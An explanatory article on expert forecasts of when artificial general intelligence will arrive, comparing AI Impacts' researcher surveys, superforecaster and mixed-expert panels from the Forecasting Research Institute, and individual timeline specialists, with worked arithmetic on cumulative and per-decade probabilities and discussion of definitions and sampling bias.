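# When experts expect AGI: probabilities by decade and the disagreement over the 2030s and 2040s

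## What does a probability of AGI "by 2040" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Attempts to date its arrival go back decades. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 surveys on the question, the first of them from 1972, and the research project AI Impacts had found around 1,300 public predictions by 2018. Many recent forecasts are probabilities rather than single dates: a forecaster gives AGI, say, a 10% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Five groups have given enough such numbers to make a comparison worthwhile:

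- Published AI researchers have papers at leading AI venues, and AI Impacts polled them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).
- Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments.
- Mixed expert panels, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, bring together specialists from AI and from other fields.
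- Forecasting crowds are the users of open websites such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast.
- AI timeline specialists study the arrival date itself and publish their own estimates.

### What counts as AGI

No definition of AGI is generally accepted. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from the valley and will at some point be inside it, but they may never be able to say exactly when they entered. In October 2026 the trade publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll is small, but the spread of answers is hard to explain unless people read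 even a stated definition differently, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes it as a sign of lasting disagreement over what AGI is.

Survey designers get round this by writing definitions of their own. Two of them, both from ESPAI, come up constantly:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is reached when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
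- **Full automation of labor (FAOL)** is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked respondents whether machines could do the work, so FAOL could be reached even if hospitals kept human surgeons out of preference. Both definitions also exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Researchers date the two very differently, even though they sound almost interchangeable. In the latest ESPAI wave, from December 2024, the year with a 50% chance was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

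Other forecasters use different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues also used the initials HLMI, but for "human-level" machine intelligence, meaning machines that beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, sets the threshold at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a timeline specialist and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

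If every system that meets a strict definition of AGI also meets a looser one, the strict version cannot be more likely than the loose one by any given year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) made the same point about earlier surveys, which mostly used less demanding definitions and so, other things being equal, should have produced earlier dates. One group that gives 40% by 2040 and another that gives 20% may therefore agree about the technology and differ only in how they define AGI.

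### The cumulative curve and the decade probability

The cumulative probability F(year) is the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of that year. It can rise or stay level as the year gets later but never fall, since AGI that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. An F(2040) of 18% includes the chance of arrival in 2028, in 2033 or in December 2040. It is easy to misread as the chance of arrival in 2040 alone or during the 2030s.

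For the chance of arrival during a decade one subtracts. Counting the 2030s from the end of 2030 to the end of 2040:

probability of arrival in the 2030s = F(2040) − F(2030)

Surveys rarely ask anyone for a whole probability curve. In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent, either by naming years and asking for probabilities or by naming probabilities and asking for years. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and combined the individual curves into one. Zhang and colleagues did the same in 2019, except that they combined the curves differently. They published the result at five-year intervals, which makes it convenient for arithmetic.

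The sample consists of 289 researchers with papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Most answered in September and October 2019, before ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their forecasts don't show what researchers expect now. In the table, the first column of percentages comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from it by subtraction and division.

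| Period | F at the end of the period | Probability of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival, given none earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2030s | 18.1% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| 2040s | 34.2% | 16.1% | 19.7% |
| 2050s | 49.7% | 15.5% | 23.6% |
| 2060s | 62.9% | 13.2% | 26.2% |
| 2070s | 73.4% | 10.5% | 28.3% |

Taken together, these researchers gave about 13 percentage points of probability to the 2030s, 16 to the 2040s, and nearly 27 beyond 2080. Whether "2040" means the start or the end of that year matters little here, because F rises by only about 1.5 points a year around then. It would matter more on a steeper curve.

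### The chance of arrival when AGI has not yet come

The last column of the table answers a different question. Suppose that 2030 ends without AGI. What is the chance of arrival in the decade that follows? The 5% of probability that lay before 2031 has dropped out, so the 13.1 points for the 2030s now have to be measured against the 95 that remain:

(F(2040) − F(2030)) / (1 − F(2030)) = 13.1 / 95.0, or about 14%

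In a thousand possible futures drawn from the curve, AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 50. Of the remaining 950, it arrives during the 2030s in 131. That leaves 819, and it arrives during the 2040s in 161 of those, or about 20%.

Further down the table, the probability for each decade peaks in the 2040s and then declines, while the chance given no earlier arrival keeps rising. Both can be true because each decade begins with fewer possible futures in which AGI hasn't arrived, so a larger share of them can still be a smaller number. Someone planning in 2019 for the whole century would use the decade probabilities. The chance given no earlier arrival would suit someone who reaches the end of 2040 without AGI and has learned nothing else since 2019, but in practice that person will have learned a great deal and would do better to draw a new curve.

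Part of the steady climb comes from the formula rather than the researchers' answers. In a gamma curve with a slow start, the chance that HLMI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, keeps rising towards a ceiling. The cumulative probability also approaches 100%, although, as Zhang and colleagues concede, some respondents may think that HLMI will never come. Those respondents' curves would level off below 100%, so the later rows of the table are less reliable.

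Kokotajlo's forecast has the opposite pattern. In the Forethought essay, Ord splits it by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends without AGI, the chance for the next is 35 out of 72, or about 49%. If that term also ends without it, the chance for the following one drops to 13 out of 37, or about 35%. This would make sense for a forecaster who expects AGI soon and would treat several years without it as evidence that the problem is harder than it looked.

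### Why a median year says little about a decade

Most headlines about AGI forecasts give a single date, usually the median year, when F reaches 50%. For the 2019 sample, that year is 2060. The median fixes one point on the curve and leaves the rest almost unconstrained.

A hypothetical forecaster might suspect that current methods will either produce AGI within about fifteen years or stall, in which case AGI will take much longer. This person might give a probability of 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 46% by 2050 and 50% by 2060.

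| | 2019 researchers | Invented forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2060 | 2060 |
| F(2030) | 5.0% | 15% |
| F(2040) | 18.1% | 40% |
| F(2050) | 34.2% | 46% |
| Arrival in the 2030s | 13.1% | 25% |
| Arrival in the 2040s | 16.1% | 6% |
| Arrival in the 2040s, given none earlier | 19.7% | 10% |

The researchers and the invented forecaster would both answer 2060 if asked for a date, but the forecaster gives the 2030s nearly twice as much probability as the researchers do, and the 2040s well under half as much. A milder version of this difference appears in real data. When Zhang and colleagues combined their respondents' answers in two ways, the 50% year hardly moved, but one curve was steeper than the other.

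A second published probability helps, but not always enough. For the 2023 wave of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That leaves 40 percentage points between those two years, but the two figures don't determine how much falls in the 2030s and how much in the 2040s, because that depends on the shape of the curve between them.

The most likely single year is no better as a summary. Kokotajlo's forecast peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AGI arrives by then, because the distribution has a long right tail. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out 10% at each end, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord remarks in the Forethought essay that if this forecast were summarized as "4 years", almost anyone would take it to mean between three and five. A forecaster who gives AGI less than a 50% chance of ever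 arriving has no median year to report, however much of that probability falls in the 2030s.

### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

A wide range of dates can reflect one person's uncertainty as well as disagreement between forecasters. Alexander's own forecast in Astral Codex Ten is 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the middle half of his probability covers 18 years. He expects AI to keep improving at longer and longer tasks, but he does not know how much AI will speed up its own development, and he allows for the possibility that he has misunderstood the whole subject.

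Disagreement is something else, and an average can make the two look identical. Imagine a hundred people in a room who each give AGI an 18% chance by 2040. In another room, 18 people are certain that AGI will come by 2040 and 82 are certain that it will not. The average is 18% in both rooms. But where everyone answers 18%, all of them are unsure, and finding out who has the best forecasting record would change nothing. Where people are certain, one camp is simply wrong, and it would be well worth knowing which. (The median answer in that room, incidentally, is 0%.)

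Real groups have both individual uncertainty and disagreement between members. The ESPAI forecasts average the individual curves, so the width of the combined curve reflects both. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people in the 2023 survey how much they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much", 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. These answers measure only perceived disagreement, and the individual curves that Grace and colleagues plotted beside the average vary widely.

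Sampling adds another source of width to published charts. The shaded band around an ESPAI curve shows how precisely the researchers have estimated the average view, given how many people answered. Grace and colleagues warn that the band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because respondents agreed more. With enough respondents, it would shrink almost to a line even if half of them expected HLMI in 2030 and the other half in 2130.

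Much of the spread in forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, even among specialists known for disagreeing. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord points out in the Forethought essay that each distribution was broad enough to overlap a good deal with the others, and that the three combined were broader still. He also argues that lasting disagreement among informed people is a reason for each of them to widen their own range, because a narrow range gives almost no chance to the possibility that a peer sees the matter more clearly. This argument assumes that the forecasters are peers. A forecaster with good grounds for thinking the others have missed something can keep a narrower range, and several timeline specialists would presumably claim to have such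 grounds.

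## What do published AI researchers expect?

AI researchers who answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. In the first survey, in 2016, researchers put the 50% date at 2061. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on the newest results, calls ESPAI the largest and longest-running survey of its kind.

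### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts doesn't accept volunteers for its survey but invites everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous year and whose e-mail address it can find. In 2022 the venues were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and the mailing list grew to around 20,000 people. All authors count equally in the results, whether they are doctoral students with one co-written paper or heads of laboratories.

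Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the team pays respondents, announces the survey in advance and sends many reminders so that people with no particular interest in the subject also respond. The invitation is deliberately vague, and in 2023 it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Before launch, the team had test respondents think aloud as they answered, to learn how they interpreted the questions.

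Each person gets a random selection of the questions, which lets the survey cover more topics without taking longer. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave forecasts for HLMI. As in 2016, some respondents received years and gave probabilities, while the others received probabilities and gave years. The choice of format shifts the dates considerably. Grace and colleagues again fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

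Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The HLMI dates therefore don't account for the chance that a war or other disaster halts research. Including that chance would lower every probability on the curve.

### From 2061 to 2042

| Wave | Respondents in the analysis | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
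| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

The 2042 figure comes from an article in Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, about the results AI Impacts published in September 2026. The article gives the 50% year but not the 10% or 90% year. It also gives the 2022 figure as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060 in their journal paper. The 2059 date comes from AI Impacts' preliminary summary, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The difference seems to come from rounding, because the summary and the journal paper both place HLMI 37 years after the survey.

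Almost all of the change in the expected date came after the summer of 2022. The date moved one year earlier in the six years between the first two waves, then another thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months. In the December 2024 wave it was five years earlier still.

Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, many people signed two public letters about AI safety, and governments began to take up regulation. The survey also expanded from two venues to six, but that does not seem to explain the drop, because respondents from the four added venues held views similar to those of the NeurIPS and ICML respondents. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents given fixed probabilities and found that a shift of that size would very rarely arise by chance (p = .0001).

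It is hard to tell whether researchers changed their forecasts because they had learned something about the technology or because the mood had changed. The survey also includes forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and 32 of these had identical wording in 2022 and 2023. On average, their 50% dates moved only one year earlier, compared with thirteen years for HLMI, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Researchers may have changed their HLMI forecasts in response to headlines and their task forecasts in response to evidence.

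But the dates for the tasks could not have come forward nearly as far, because respondents in 2023 expected all but six of the survey's 39 tasks to have at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. If researchers in 2022 placed a task eight years away and its date then came forward by one year, it would be a little under six years away fourteen months later. The wait would have shrunk by more than a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, which is not very different in proportion.

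Of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates by 2023 and three had earlier ones, even though the forecast date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Some delay was unavoidable, because a task expected by 2022 that nobody has achieved needs a new date. Still, many researchers probably don't build their HLMI forecasts from concrete milestones, since that method would be unlikely to produce later dates for most tasks and an earlier one for HLMI.

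Grace and colleagues also estimated a date by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extending that rate forward. The median projection reached human level 19 years after the 2023 survey, compared with 24 years for the direct HLMI question. The method assumes a constant rate of progress, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said the first half. Allowing for acceleration would make the projected dates earlier. However, human-level performance in one area is less than HLMI requires, so the two estimates are not as close as they appear.

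### The same people, three years apart

Each wave of ESPAI uses a new list of authors, so a change in the median can mean either that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered. The second explanation is plausible because many newcomers enter the field every year.

For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues went back to people who had already answered in 2016. This group's median forecast was 2062 in the 2016 survey, close to the result for all respondents that year, and 2076 in the 2019 survey. The expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57.

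The ESPAI waves on either side show no such swing, since the 2016 and 2022 forecasts differ by only a year. Forecasts may have moved later and then back, or the returning respondents may have been unusual. They were at most a part of the 352 people in the first wave, and the median of a small group can move a long way when a few members revise their answers. Many researchers may also have no settled date in mind and would name a different year if asked again a month later.

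Loose answers of this kind affect the comparison between 2022 and 2023 less, because random variation mostly cancels out across hundreds of people and a significance test allows for the rest. The thirteen-year drop is therefore much better established than the panel's fourteen-year rise, despite their similar size. The panel matters more as a caution about individual forecasts and about trends. When its members answered the question a second time, they gave dates more than a decade later than before, even though machine learning was advancing. The move from 2060 to 2047 to 2042 may therefore not continue into the 2030s in the next wave.

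### The 2023 answers by decade

The 2023 wave is the latest one with enough points on its curve to divide by decade. HLMI reaches 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and the curve also passes through roughly 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The values for 2030, 2040 and 2050 have to come from interpolation, here by drawing straight lines between the known points. For 2040, which lies nine years into the sixteen-year stretch from 2031 to 2047:

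F(2040) = 20 + 30 × 9/16, or about 37%

The same method gives 17.5% by 2030 and 51% by 2050. The table's last column repeats the results of Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey for comparison. The decimals are there only to make the columns add up.

| Period | F at the end of the period, 2023 wave (interpolated) | Probability of arrival in the period, 2023 wave | Probability of arrival in the period, 2019 survey |
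|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| 2030s | 36.9% | 19.4% | 13.1% |
| 2040s | 51.4% | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| After 2050 | – | 48.6% | 65.8% |

The figure for 2040 is fairly reliable. A single line from 2027 to 2047, without the 20% point, gives 36%. The figure for 2050 is less reliable because the interpolated curve has a sharp corner at 2047, where its rise slows from nearly two percentage points a year to less than half a point. An average of many smooth curves would not have such a corner.

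If the real curve flattens gradually, it runs above the straight lines between its known points. The cumulative probability would then be 37% to 42% by 2040 and 51% to 56% by 2050, which leaves 19 to 25 percentage points for the 2030s and 9 to 19 for the 2040s. Any curve that keeps flattening puts at least as much probability in the 2030s as in the 2040s, whereas the researchers in 2019 put more in the 2040s.

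The change since 2019 is probably larger than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues set an easier threshold for HLMI, which should have produced earlier dates. Their dates were later anyway, although they also combined the individual curves differently.

Nearly half of the 2023 probability still falls after 2050, and a fifth after 2110.

The 37% for 2040 also assumes that science continues undisrupted. Someone who accepts that figure but sees a 10% chance of a disruption severe enough to rule out HLMI by then would put the overall probability at 90% of 37%, or about 33%.

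The 2024 wave allows only a rough guess. It puts the chance at 50% by 2042. If its curve rises near the midpoint at the same rate as the 2023 curve, just under two percentage points a year, the chance by 2040 is about 46%. Without a value for 2030, the share of that 46% that falls in the 2030s is unknown.

### Who is missing from the sample

Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its survey don't respond. The response rate was 15% in 2023. For the 2024 wave, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, or 10%. The team then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents because it had invited them by mistake, which left 1,580.

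*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarized the 2023 results for the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter named lilly doubted that a survey with such a low response rate was worth much. Lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very worried about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently from those who responded.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace's reply first compares ESPAI's response rates with those of similar surveys. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but longer mailing lists had lower rates, and it predicted about 10% for lists of over 20,000 people. By that standard, ESPAI did well in 2023 and about as expected in 2024. A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. If the 15% who answered in 2023 gave HLMI a 37% chance by 2040, and the other 85% would have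 given 23%, the true average for the whole list would be about 25%.

The useful evidence is about how the people who answered differ from those who did not. AI Impacts can nearly rule out that people left when they reached a question they disliked. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most the first three pages, of which only the third mentioned human extinction.

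In the FAQ, Grace also tests whether people already worried about AI inflate the results. She took only the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5%, the same as for everyone. This is a good answer to lilly's objection about risk, but a weaker defence of the HLMI dates, because a sample can be balanced in its worries and still lean towards early or late arrival. The vague invitation also helps less with the dates. It concealed the questions about extinction, but anyone who read "the future of AI progress" could guess that the survey would ask for forecasts, and people who consider such forecasts worthless had a reason to delete the e-mail.

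The most relevant check on the forecast dates compares response rates across demographic groups. AI Impacts looked up details about many people who had not responded in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had taken part at similar rates. Women responded at only about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up around a tenth of the list, so their lower participation cannot have changed the results much.

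People who took their first degree in Asia were another exception, responding at 84% of the overall rate. Their underrepresentation matters more because they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with a first degree from North America in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would have produced earlier dates.

The correction is probably small. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the people on the list took their first degree in Asia and give HLMI a 45% chance by 2040, while everyone else gives it 33%. Responding at 84% of the overall rate, this group would make up about 34% of the sample. Restoring its share to 40% would raise the average forecast by less than one percentage point.

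These researchers publish at the same venues and have access to the same results, yet their forecasts vary with the region where they studied as undergraduates. Perhaps people from different regions work on different problems or have seen different rates of adoption. Whatever the cause, technical knowledge alone does not determine their forecasts, and a change in where AI researchers come from could move the survey's median even if no one changed their mind.

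According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes the 2024 sample probably gives too little weight to people at frontier AI companies, because these companies have published less and less at the six venues. These people see unreleased models and know their employers' plans, so the survey misses information that other researchers don't have. Underrepresenting them may also make the survey's dates later, if they share their chief executives' expectations. But they also have a commercial and personal stake in believing their work will succeed soon.

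The whole list may also be biased in the other direction, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot reveal this bias, because both groups chose the field. Nobody has measured how much the absence of frontier staff offsets it.

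Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast poorly. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. HLMI depends on some of those factors, such as how much companies will spend on computing and whether machines can do a job more cheaply than people. In the FAQ, Grace sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and a few thousand informed people often guess better than whoever is making the decision.

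## What do superforecasters and mixed expert panels expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute asks subject experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI. In its spring 2026 results, both groups give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050. In 2022, superforecasters gave a probability for 2050 that was less than half the experts', though the question was different and far fewer people answered it.

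### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts about catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity and about technologies that might cause one. They worked through four stages, partly in teams, and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's accuracy. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

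For the AGI question, participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. This wording avoids a long definition, but it makes the forecasts depend on Bostrom's standards as well as on the technology. Bostrom was born in 1973, so for 2100 most participants presumably treated him as a stand-in for any careful observer.

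Rose Hadshar published the median answers in a post written with the institute. The last column of the table comes from subtraction.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Between 2030 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 19.5 points |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 42.5 points |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 37 points |

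Nobody gave a figure for 2040, so the last column covers the 2030s and 2040s together. Splitting them requires assuming a shape for the curve. A straight line from 2030 to 2050 puts the superforecasters at about 11% by 2040 and divides their 19.5 percentage points evenly between the decades. A Weibull curve, a common choice for waiting times, rises more slowly at first. If it starts in late 2022 and matches the same 2030 and 2050 figures, it gives about 7% by 2040, with 6 points in the 2030s and 13 in the 2040s. Both curves therefore imply that superforecasters put at most about 10 points in the 2030s. For all experts, the straight line gives 24% by 2040 and the Weibull curve gives 19%.

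These are small groups. Only about a third of the superforecasters in the tournament answered the question. The median of five AI experts is the third-highest answer, so the 9% by 2030 is one person's estimate.

The same tournament had a more concrete question about "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it
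- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 (90% range 2035–2120), and experts gave 2046 (2029–2097). On the Bostrom question, a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 answers reaches 50% in about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. These dates are later, so both groups apparently thought Bostrom would require more than those four abilities.

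After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked a larger group about AGI by 2070. This time it defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world just as deeply. The median was 13% among 78 superforecasters, 25% among 59 experts and 20% among the 23 AI experts. The superforecasters' 13% is lower than the 20.5% they gave for 2050 on the Bostrom question, despite the later date. The stricter definition probably explains much of the difference. But most of the 78 had not answered the Bostrom question, and they may have been more sceptical than those who had. They also answered without incentives or team discussion.

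Hadshar reports a rough cross-check on the Bostrom figures, using a model by the timeline specialist Ajeya Cotra that estimates when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. With some of the superforecasters' other forecasts as inputs, the model gives a probability of about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. The first two figures are close to the superforecasters' direct answers. However, the calculation kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation such a system needs, so the result is partly her forecast.

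In the teams' written arguments, participants who expected AGI soon extrapolated from the language models of the previous year or two. Those who expected it late pointed to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI, or argued that deep learning would need another fundamental breakthrough. One team also cited Cotra, the Metaculus forecasts and the AI Impacts survey as evidence, so its members' forecasts were not fully independent of other groups' forecasts at the time. Agreement between groups is weaker confirmation when they rely on one another's forecasts.

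### Who is on the LEAP panel

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025 as a roughly monthly survey planned to last three years. AI Impacts invites every author at certain venues, but the institute picks prominent people whom a government might consult. The Forecasting Research Institute broke the panel of 339 experts down by field when it announced the project:

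| Field | Experts | Share of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy and think tanks | 119 | 35% |
| Computer science | 76 | 22% |
| AI industry | 76 | 22% |
| Economics | 68 | 20% |

More than half of these experts work in policy or economics. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for the companies that build the most advanced models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia).

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most of the superforecasters finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Those contests dealt largely with geopolitical events whose outcomes were soon known. Good results there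 show care with probabilities, but nobody has yet been able to check whether the skill extends to a technology that may be decades away.

### The 2026 question

In Wave 8 of LEAP, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

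- **Performance:** in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- **Cost:** running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The word "every" makes the first condition demanding. A system that outperforms nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but fails at a fifth of air traffic controllers' tasks would not count. But the definition does not require AGI to do physical work, which HLMI in the AI Impacts survey includes, or to cost no more than a human worker.

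A footnote in the same announcement describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The required performance rises from the 90th percentile to the best human, but the footnote omits the cost limit and doesn't mention every occupation. A panelist who used the footnote's version could reasonably give a different date.

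The forecasts also depend on a vote. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. If panelists reach that view at different times, a majority will form after the first of them are convinced, possibly years after. The institute has planned LEAP for only three years, so anyone forecasting a date in the 2040s has to imagine what a similar future panel would decide. The institute also based an earlier question about AI progress by 2030 on a panel vote, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticized how the institute had reported the answers.

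The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Panelists then assumed this would happen and estimated when. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, and their median year was 2047.

### From conditional to unconditional probabilities

The year 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives this century. The experts also think there is a 20% chance that it will not, or at least that no majority will recognize it. To get the overall chance by a given year, one multiplies:

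P(by year) = P(before 2100) × P(by year, given arrival before 2100)

For 2050 this gives 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. The other years work the same way:

| Period | Conditional probability by the end | Overall probability by the end | Overall probability in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2039 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 2040–2050 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2051–2065 | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| 2066–2099 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
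| Not before 2100 | – | – | 20% |

By coincidence, the answers divide the future into five equally likely parts, and "not this century" is as likely as "by 2039".

The overall median falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 is 50%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so their overall median is about 2057, and quoting 2050 is about seven years too early. The superforecasters' figures give a 40% chance by 2047. The announcement does not include their 25% and 75% years, but if their probability rises after the median at the same rate as the experts' does, their overall median is about 2054.

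A straight line between the experts' estimates for 2039 and 2050 gives a probability of about 22% by the end of 2040, which leaves 18 points for the 2040s. If 2040 ends without AGI, the chance that it arrives during the 2040s is 18 out of 78, or 23%. The 2030s are harder to isolate because the experts' earliest reported estimate is for 2039. The 22% includes any probability they give to the years up to 2030, so it is an upper limit for the 2030s. If they gave 5% by 2030, about 17 points would remain for the 2030s.

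All these figures are approximations because each is one group median multiplied by another. The two medians may come from different people, while the true figure depends on how each person combined their own answers to the two questions. In the invented example below, three panelists give the same set of answers in both cases, but Ana and Carla swap their conditional probabilities.

| | Before 2100 | Case 1: by 2050, given that | Case 1: overall | Case 2: by 2050, given that | Case 2: overall |
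|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 20% | 19% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| Carla | 50% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% in both cases, but the true median of the overall forecasts is 47.5% in one and 25% in the other. Multiplying the medians would be exact if panelists who were more confident of AGI this century always expected it sooner. Real panelists probably tend to follow this pattern, since a person who thinks AGI is easy will tend to find it both likely and near, so the error for LEAP may be modest. The institute could remove the error by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

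### How far the panelists disagree

Answers from earlier waves suggest that the panelists' AGI forecasts in Wave 8 vary widely, though the announcement of the results doesn't give their spread. Murphy and colleagues analyzed the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let people express a range, and found that 51% of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. When the institute asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

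Profession explains little of this disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts from four fields, two fields at a time, on questions where one answer clearly implies faster AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the institute's 5% threshold, so a few of the differences may be real, but they showed no consistent pattern of sceptical economists and optimistic technologists. With around 70 people in most fields, the comparisons could easily miss moderate differences. The results also can't show what employees of the leading AI companies think as a group, because those employees are a minority of the industry respondents.

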